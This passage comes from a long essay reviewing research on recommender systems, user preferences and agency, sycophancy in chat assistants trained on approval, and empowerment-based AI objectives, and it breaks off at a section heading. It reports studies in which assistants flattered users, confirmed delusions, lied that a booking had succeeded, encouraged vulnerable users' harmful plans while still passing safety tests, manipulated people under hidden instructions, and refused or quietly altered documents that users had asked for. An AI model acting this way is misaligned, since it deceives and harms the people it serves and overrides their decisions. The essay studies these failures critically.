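This result counts against the hope that reflection makes people fair-minded. The Facebook audit found that people's considered answers were less biased by race and religion than their clicks, but Milli and colleagues found no such improvement with politics. People may sincerely prefer not to hear from their political opponents. Respecting that preference might be bad for democracy, but it is hard to call it dehumanising. The simulated feed also drew on only about twenty tweets for each person, half of them selected for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to show.

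People may also want different things for themselves and for others. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, participants chose better sources than an engagement-based feed did and found the result more satisfying. The researchers used an imaginary person to make participants less likely to give answers that made them look good, but people often choose more responsibly for others than for themselves. The researchers also left out people who showed no gap between what they said and did, so the study can't show how common such gaps are.

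Asking users helps the quitter, provided she is asked when she isn't hungry, but it helps less in the other hard cases. The jazz lover will say he wants jazz whether the app introduced him to something wonderful or wore him down, and Alice will give her assistant top marks. Kim and colleagues also point out that nobody can rate every post they see, and that ratings of a few posts are hard to generalise.

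### Letting people give instructions

Controls let people say what they want without waiting for a survey. *PILOT* (2025) notes that some people already try to influence their feeds by changing their behaviour, for instance by not clicking on something they're curious about. It is one of several recent proposals for controls that would make this unnecessary. In the design described in *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), users type instructions in ordinary language, and the settings page lists them. Users can change each instruction later, or use buttons to strengthen or weaken it. A viewer could ask for less celebrity gossip even though she always clicks on it.

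Such controls let people express their reasons better than surveys do. "No football until my exam is over" contains a condition that no rating of a football clip could express. But few people use the controls that feeds already have, and those controls often don't work, according to research cited in *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which proposes another way to control feeds in ordinary language. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports that a conversational system reduced complaints about disliked content on a working platform. Using a control more doesn't always improve what people see, though. The system's suggestion buttons raised clicks on the interface by 3.3 per cent but didn't significantly improve the feed on their own.

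More detailed controls may help people understand their feeds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much weight to give five kinds of data, such as search history and friends' activity. The mock-up also included a diary of how their actions had changed their recommendations. Participants said these features helped them see how they influenced the feed. However, interviews about a mock-up can't show how many people would still use the sliders after a month.

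Some people know that something is wrong with their feed but not what to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) observes that controls are useless to someone who doesn't know "which knob to turn". A system could suggest changes, but its suggestions might influence what the person asks for.

Designers must also decide when an instruction should bind a user who later changes her mind. Someone who tells her pantry on Sunday to order no crisps may tell it on Tuesday night to ignore that. If the pantry obeys at once, the control is only as strong as her willpower. If it refuses, it overrides a clear request from an adult. It seems better for the pantry to act on the new request only after a waiting period she chose in advance, as long as she can change that rule on a calmer day. This still requires judging which of her requests to trust, but she makes that judgement herself.

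### Wanting to want something

People have preferences about their own preferences, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call meta-preferences in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or hate exercise but wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin add that people can want their tastes to change in future, and say that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their tastes change, and may welcome a change that comes from learning something but resent one that someone else engineered.

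Ashton and Franklin object that a penalty for changing people's tastes, such as the one based on a random feed, can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A food app that gradually taught the mushroom hater to like mushrooms would be penalised heavily, even though he would be grateful for the change.

This approach relies on reflective endorsement, which is what a person approves of after informed and unhurried thought. It handles the quitter better than stated preference does, because it covers how she feels about her craving as well as whether she wants crisps tonight. That doesn't mean every guilty pleasure should go, since, as Ashton and Franklin point out, people don't necessarily want to lose the ones they have. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, liked having a few small bags.

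The jazz lover is a good test. We can ask whether he wanted an app to broaden his taste, and whether he is glad that it did so in this way. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people *before* showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This would require good forecasts of how recommendations change people. It could also make a music app tiresome, so it seems best to ask only about large changes.

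Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change people's meta-preferences and so obtain their consent. Alice might come to enjoy fast food and also to believe that worrying about food is neurotic and that she is better off without the worry. She would then endorse her new taste on reflection.

### Which version of a person should decide?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues study such cases by letting a person's reward function change and letting the system influence that change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He starts out opposed to them and would score the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would score each later one +100. The table shows what the system should do, depending on whose judgement counts.

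| Whose judgement counts | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Convert him, if it looks at least three steps ahead |
| Bob at the end | Convert him, even if it looks only one step ahead |
| Bob at the start | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | Leave him alone |
| Every Bob he might become | Do nothing |

Over three steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than doing nothing. Judging the system by Bob's initial views seems to solve this problem, but it also means that the system should work to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Judging it by the views he would have had without its influence rules out helping him develop beyond them. The strictest rule allows only actions that every possible version of Bob would consider at least as good as inaction, which in his case leaves only inaction.

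One could instead prioritise the judgement of a single version of Bob, such as Bob when calm and fully informed. This comes closest to reflective endorsement, but Carroll and colleagues point out that someone must still choose the version. Even a good choice can have strange results. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that helped him achieve his ambition would make him miserable and turn him against poetry.

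Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain fairly hopeful, because people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of which wishes count. Teachers often do the same for their pupils. But pupils can complain to their parents or the head, and a company may have millions of users, so it should perhaps be more cautious than a teacher about relying on good sense.

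### Does serving people's intentions leave them with less agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a system can harm people by doing what they intend. They think most research on AI safety treats intentions as fixed, although experience and other people help to form them. Simple, predictable intentions are easier to satisfy, so a powerful system that tries to satisfy people's intentions will tend to make those intentions simpler. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

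They illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses between four actions. The actions differ in how likely they are to pay off, but each is worth the same on average. When the value the person places on each action drifts at random, the person keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever action seems best and raises the value the person places on it, by only 1/200 as much as the random influences. Over 10,000 choices, one action comes to dominate. The person also earns more than before, so this would count as a success by a measure of satisfaction.

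The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it isn't evidence that they do, but it shows how weak influences can add up. Random pushes partly cancel out, while 10,000 nudges in the same direction, each 1/200 the size of a random push, add up to 50 random pushes that all go the same way. When the researchers gave the AI only the person's starting values, as some have proposed for recommenders, the loss of options was smaller but still happened.

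Mitelut and colleagues conclude that a system should protect agency as a separate goal. Their proposed objective scores each possible action on how well people would judge it to serve their intentions and on how much agency it would leave them and others, then adds the two scores. The agency score adds up the value of the goals open to each person, with a penalty for any goal that becomes less valuable or harder to reach.

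A commenter on the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argued that a system that learned what people want would learn to protect their agency, because the preference for agency is "a paradigmatic human value". One of the researchers answered that human values are flexible, and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink. The commenter seems right about a system that learns people's values before influencing them, but not about one that keeps learning from the people it influences. Someone who lets an assistant choose her meals, then her clothes and then her holidays may gradually care less about choosing, and a system that kept up with her current values would have less and less reason to protect her ability to choose.

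A defender could also blame the reward a system gets for changing people's intentions, and argue that designers should remove it. Removing it would help, but the simulation with fixed starting values shows that a system can influence people without any incentive to do so.

I think the best reply is that protecting agency separately requires someone to decide which goals count. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and they want AI systems, not people, to do more and more of the judging. The quitter wants to lose an option, so a rule against losing options would penalise the pantry for helping her unless someone had decided that eating crisps was not a worthwhile goal. The snacker might disagree with that decision. A system that makes such decisions for people treats them as people to be looked after whose own views need not count, which is one of the objections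 critics raise to engagement ranking.

Starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as Mitelut and colleagues suggest, avoids much of this difficulty. A system could refuse to help take away people's political rights or freedom from slavery, even if they came to approve of losing them, and still let them decide for themselves whether to eat crisps.

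## Do chat assistants trained on user approval have the same problem?

Chat assistants trained on user approval can have the same problem, because approval, like a click, is a proxy for what people want. Users can tell an assistant what they want in words, which are clearer than clicks, but developers still have to score its answers to train it, and they have taken those scores largely from people's approval. A man who types "be honest, is this poem any good?" may give a higher rating to an answer that flatters the poem.

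### How approval becomes a reward

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to continue text from an enormous collection. Developers then train it on examples of good answers (OpenAI, quoted in Willison 2025). After that, human raters compare the model's answers and pick the better one. For example, if a woman asks whether to send her sister an angry email, a rater might choose between a reply that agrees with her and corrects the spelling and one that suggests waiting until morning.

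The preference model learns to predict that choice. It gives each reply a score, and a standard formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the agreeable reply scores 2 and the cautious one scores 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the rater will pick the agreeable one. If the rater picks the cautious one instead, training moves the scores closer together or reverses them. After many comparisons, the model can score replies that nobody has rated. So far this is an ordinary behavioural prediction objective, and the behaviour it predicts is the choice of a reply.

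Next, the assistant answers new requests, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. This stage plays the same role as a feed's sorting rule because it rewards the assistant for getting approval rather than predicting it.

Ratings have some advantages over clicks. A rater reads the whole answer and judges it, which is less automatic than tapping a thumbnail. The rater is also often a paid stranger, who has no stake in hearing that a user's email to their sister is justified. However, a stranger won't see how the sister reacts to it. And while a feed can only choose from what people have uploaded, an assistant writes its own answers, so training can adapt every sentence to what raters like.

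Developers no longer train chat assistants on approval alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central part, but that developers now often generate training examples from written specifications, or "constitutions", which set out how an assistant should behave. A specification can tell an assistant not to flatter people even if they enjoy it, but developers may still use approval to teach the specification. OpenAI said it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help its models learn to apply its principles, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

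### When users' thumbs become the target

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please people at the expense of the truth. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

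The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had felt the model was slightly "off". However, nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because trials with users had gone well, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account from DeepLearning.AI. The trials therefore favoured the version people liked in the short term, much as a feed's trials may favour a version that makes its users easier to please.

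OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode was not a clean experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already run one with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, talk to the simulated users, then retrained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and repeated the process.

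Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users said they wanted to return to drugs or steal something, and rewarded support for the idea, the assistant learned to encourage them. In another setting, it tried to book a trip but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in the current weather.

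The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way, describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encourage their worst ideas, but gave everyone else sensible advice.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of users in both groups, while encouragement gets one from 90 per cent of vulnerable users and 10 per cent of the rest. Encouraging everybody would reduce average approval from 60 to 11.6 per cent. Encouraging only the vulnerable, and giving everyone else sensible advice, would raise it to 60.6 per cent (0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 90). A company would hardly notice the extra 0.6 points, but training on approval would still push the assistant towards encouraging vulnerable users.

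Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harm but improved the assistant's scores on safety tests, so a developer could wrongly think the problem was solved. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem.

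The experiment shows that training on user approval can produce steering without anyone intending it, and that averages can hide which users are being steered. But it used a small model from 2024 and simulated users, so it can't show how today's assistants treat people. The researchers also chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they admit that one setting was unrealistic.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

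Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in real use of Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, pressure him into putting the local economy ahead of conservation when that isn't what he values, or write his comment to the planners and misstate his position. He could still have written a better comment himself, so this definition concerns what happens to a person in a particular situation, not what they are capable of. What it describes therefore differs from a loss of user agency, though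 the two often overlap.

A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The researchers compare this potential to that in a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and explains the illness, and so could easily mislead the patient, though most doctors don't.

The sample contained 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One version of Claude removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The table shows what the researchers counted as severe, and how often they found signs that a distortion had actually occurred.

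| Distortion | Example of severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% of conversations |
| Value judgement | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements as a matter of course | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% of conversations |

Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common kind, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were each severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind. In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, and distortion was more likely in those conversations.

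The rate varied greatly by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing than by inventing things. Some users described ordinary glitches and coincidences as evidence that people were spying on them, and it replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Such an assistant may seem to take a person's reasons seriously, but it isn't responding to them, because it would have agreed whatever they were. The cases involving users' actions often concerned messages to partners and relatives that Claude wrote and users sent word for word. Some users regretted sending them and wrote that "it wasn't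 me".

The counts of actual distortion are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to say so. The counts are also based on a model's judgements of single conversations, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. Other assistants may have quite different rates. The study also doesn't show that Claude caused the problems, because people who already believe that someone is following them may be more likely to seek confirmation.

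The same caution applies to a second sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over that period, especially from about June 2025. New models had come out shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have sent in fewer ratings about basic errors because Claude made fewer of them.

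### Do people approve of it?

Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects.

When there were signs of a distortion, users' approval depended on whether they had noticed it. Approval was well below average for distorted actions and value judgements, which users often regretted, but above average for distorted beliefs. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might therefore discourage an assistant from writing break-up messages that people regret, but reward it for confirming conspiracy theories.

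This doesn't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covered a whole conversation, only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical assistant.

Developers can reward an assistant using something other than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation, so if the preference model favoured disempowering answers, they should become more common among the selected answers as N grows.

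The rate hardly changed. This is a better result than the thumbs data suggests, and it is evidence against the idea that every system trained on approval must cater to people's weaknesses. But the preference model didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers, even though less disempowering ones were often available. The model that judged the answers was inconsistent, and the researchers say the true effect may be smaller than they measured. The prompts were also artificial, so the test is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

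### Does it matter how well the assistant knows you?

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial from Google DeepMind, tested whether an assistant that has more information about its users affects them more, as we would expect if prediction were the main danger. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a questionnaire.

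People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and found it more competent and useful. People in the personalised groups noticed the personalisation, but these feelings grew no faster among them. Personalisation also did not make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions, regret what they had shared or lose confidence in themselves.

However, the number of personal details people revealed per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day when the chatbot remembered them, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. People whose chatbot remembered them didn't report having more intimate conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more. They also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a task at the end.

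By the end, people were less comfortable asking other humans for advice, except in the questionnaire group, who were as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that a chatbot repeating facts from a form seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. This is only a guess, but if it is right, some kinds of personalisation do less harm than no personalisation.

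At first, both personalised groups said they were less likely to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people disliked a stranger knowing so much about them, but on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no stored information to use. The researchers acknowledge in a note that this chatbot's instructions may explain the difference.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so five days of thinking about relationships might account for some of the changes. It was also short, and the differences were mostly small. Still, it suggests that regular use can change people's attitudes even when the assistant can't predict their behaviour any better than a stranger's. Limiting the information assistants have about their users would protect privacy but might do little to prevent dependence.

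### Telling a model to keep people talking

Companies can also change an assistant's objective without retraining it, by adding instructions that users never see. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension product or confiding in the assistant about a problem. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics.

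The researchers told two models to prioritise outcomes such as prolonging the conversation, making the user more dependent or steering them towards an option. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it instead to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction much changed how well the simulated user, played by GPT-4o, resisted. So an objective that favours engagement can make a model more manipulative, but this seems to depend on the model's earlier training. Because the instructions covered several aims, the experiment can't isolate the effect of prolonging conversations. Real people may also resist more or less than GPT-4o does.

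*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by another Google DeepMind team, with 10,101 real people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers told it to use them. The figure was 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

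Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy, and both did better than information cards. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of an assistant's influence. An assistant told to keep subscribers from cancelling could affect their decisions a good deal without using any of the tactics counted.

### What if people want to defer?

People often have good reasons to let someone else decide, so a defender of approval might say that these researchers are too suspicious. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer, and they don't count deference as disempowering in itself. Most drivers who rely on satellite navigation don't mind that they can no longer steer by the stars. A man who struggles with words might ask an assistant to write to a grieving friend, and send the result because it says exactly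 what he feels. The study could flag a habit of doing this as potential distortion, even though he got what he wanted.

This is a good reason not to treat every flagged conversation as harmful. It is a weaker defence of sycophancy, because someone who defers to a sycophant mostly gets their own opinion back. Sycophancy, like Kant's lying promise, works only on people who don't recognise it. The users who thought people were spying on them took each "CONFIRMED" as further proof, but the assistant's agreement would have meant nothing to them if they had known it would confirm almost anything.

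Deference is also less of a free choice when people have no alternative. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Many knew they might become dependent or hear only one side, but they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. One said, "I do wish I had somebody to talk this through." Participants also described benefits, including help putting their feelings into words. The study recruited people who already relied on chatbots, so it can't show how common such cases are. But their continued use is poor evidence that they were happy with how the chatbots treated them, and taking the chatbots away might leave them worse off.

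### Optimising for wellbeing instead

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing. It gives the example of someone who keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous signals mean. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, and raters would probably like it. Repeated for weeks, it may stop the person from facing the truth, but raters judging a single reply can't detect that.

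The results come late, so if a person is happier in March, it is hard to know which of several hundred replies in January helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first would score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone to tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. The second would come from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third would come from following people up and comparing whole conversations, favouring those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

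The second of these is also a prediction objective, with a better target, but that target can still mislead. Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet until she was content to eat badly, would report no regret and high satisfaction. A system trained on follow-up surveys could still score better by changing what people regret. Anderson and colleagues want separate targets for truthfulness and agency, which would help, but developers would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

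Anderson and colleagues also take seriously the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks things through with them, or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues concede that default settings and labels could still push people towards one role.

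Some assistants already overrule people without asking. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models spend ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove Alex, an employee. The executive then reversed course, for instance by asking for an email offering Alex the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the requested document in only 4 of 45 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first, while GPT-5.5 supplied it every time. All five models tested without the earlier discussion wrote it every time. Of the documents supplied after the discussion, 36 per cent contained unrequested changes, such as an apology.

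Yang then tested how such changes affect people. In a role-play with a scripted assistant, 360 participants backed a start-up, changed their minds and asked for a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Forty-five sent that letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they had meant to cancel. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people sent a letter, but those who did sent the one they had asked for.

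A coach that quietly changes a letter instead of objecting openly gives people no chance to argue. Anderson and colleagues are therefore right to insist that a coach explain itself. A coach that remembered months of conversations would have even more material for deciding that someone didn't mean what they said.

One of the public reports Yang collected came from a programmer who was learning to design software. At the start of a project, the programmer told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code anyway, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Unlike the executive who wanted Alex back, the programmer had asked for this kind of help.

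## Can an AI be trained to increase what its users are able to do?

The programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code wanted to become more capable rather than get a finished program. Some researchers have tried to train AI systems with a similar aim. The system tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next, and leaves the person to decide how to use it. Because it doesn't try to infer what the person wants, it would avoid the smart pantry's mistake of guessing wrong.

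The usual measure of this influence is called empowerment. It covers only part of user agency because it leaves out how people form their goals and why they choose as they do.

### Measuring influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in their 2005 paper *Empowerment*. They were looking for something that any organism would do well to increase. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. All three provide options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly discovered that the player with more available moves is usually better off.

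Counting available actions isn't enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treated an action as a message sent into the world, and what the person perceives afterwards as the message received. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about the message sent from the message received. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If people's actions make no difference to what happens, the mutual information is zero.

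Mutual information also depends on how often someone chooses each action, so Klyubin and colleagues used the highest value that any way of choosing could produce. This maximum is called the channel capacity:

Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is an action or a series of actions, S is the state that follows, and H is uncertainty in bits. H(S) is our uncertainty about that state before we know what the person did, and H(S | A) is our uncertainty once we know.

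Suppose a woman is in a corridor with two unlocked doors, and always reaches the room she chooses. If she is equally likely to choose either, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up, and none once we know which door she took. Her empowerment is the difference, 1 bit. If a caretaker unlocks doors to six more rooms, her empowerment rises to 3 bits, because identifying one room out of eight takes three yes-or-no questions.

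*Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that when the result of every action is certain, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states they can reach. Another door into a room they can already reach would therefore add nothing. Suppose someone on an open tiled floor takes five steps, each time moving one tile in any of four directions or standing still. They can choose from 3,125 sequences of moves, but these end on only 61 different tiles, so their empowerment is about 5.9 bits.

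Unreliable results, which engineers call noise, reduce empowerment. Suppose the woman takes a lift to one of two rooms on different floors. If the lift fails to move one time in ten, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.9. If it goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.53, because her arrival on a floor no longer proves that she chose it. If it goes to the wrong floor half the time, her empowerment is zero, because she is equally likely to reach either floor whichever button she presses.

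### What people could do and what they actually do

Empowerment measures how much influence people could have, regardless of how they behave. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares measuring it to removing whatever controls an organism's body and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A woman who could go through any of eight open doors has 3 bits of empowerment, even if she spends every day in the kitchen.

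This approach doesn't penalise people for having settled habits. But it requires considering every way they might act, which soon becomes impractical, and it counts options they would never use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) proposes a measure called effective empowerment, which uses people's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. It sums the mutual information between each action and the states that follow, giving less weight to later actions.

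If the woman goes only to the kitchen and the garden, and equally often to each, every choice gives her 1 bit of effective empowerment, however many doors are open. If she goes to the kitchen 90 per cent of the time and to the garden otherwise, the figure is 0.47 bits, and if she always goes to the kitchen it is zero.

Rewarding an AI for its users' effective empowerment reverses the incentive to steer them into predictable habits. Users who choose each of their options equally often are the hardest to predict, and their effective empowerment can also be the highest, so the AI would gain nothing by making them more predictable.

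However, an AI trained to increase effective empowerment might score better by making people less predictable, which isn't always an improvement. Hume's honest friend has no effective empowerment over the silver inkstand because he never takes it, but this is hardly a defect in him. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes a similar point about people pursuing a goal. Someone who knows what she wants and always takes the best route to it doesn't act randomly. Getting the highest possible score for influence generally requires some randomness, so the paper calls pursuing a goal and maximising influence "opposite activities".

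### Helping without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was probably the first paper to use empowerment to help real people. Its method adds a weighted estimate of the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant receives.

The first experiment simulated a person trapped among blocks on a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but wasn't given the person's destination. For comparison, another assistant estimated the destination from the person's movements, much as the machine does in an assistance game. The results below are for a person who started in the centre with a block on each side.

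| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. The person then stood next to it and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues, so neither made progress. Increasing empowerment avoided this but took longer, so it seems most useful when a wrong guess would have serious consequences or the possible goals are hard to list.

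Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls but wasn't given the flags' location. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each position and rewarded the copilot for how varied their end points were. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the extra reward.

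The copilot did this by slowing and steadying the spacecraft. Players agreed that it made parts of the game easier. Their ratings of their own control also rose, from 3.6 to 4.7 out of 7, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of questions they had asked. Some players said they gained stability but lost some control over sideways movement. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. This might be expected, since a hovering spacecraft, unlike one that has landed, can still go almost anywhere.

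Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to maximise the number of states that another agent could reach, as a measure of how much choice it had. They tested this only with simulated agents, on grids with doors and dead ends, in a foraging game and in a game of tag. The helpers did about as well as helpers trained directly on the other agent's success, and sometimes better. But a helper that looked only a few steps ahead could end up blocking the other agent's path, because a dead end offers few places to go next, even when it contains what that agent is looking for.

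Myers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in more complicated settings. Their helper learns two scores for how likely each possible future state is, one that takes into account what the person has just done and one that doesn't. The helper's reward is based on the difference between the scores, which measures how much the person's action mattered.

They tested the helper on grids with up to ten blocks and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained by imitation played the human cook. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

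| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new helper did best in all three, while the older empowerment method never beat a helper that moved at random. In one game, the new helper followed the cook's lead. It waited until the cook put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although filling a second, nearly full pot might have been quicker. Myers and colleagues did not test the helper with real people, who may behave less consistently than the simulated cook.

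Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, people's average reward (how well they get what they want) is at least a constant times the square root of their effective empowerment. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach any state, that the helper looks far enough ahead, and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Real goals aren't spread evenly. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which limits the kinds of holiday a family can take, though nobody wants an assistant that prevents people from having children.

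### Influence without success

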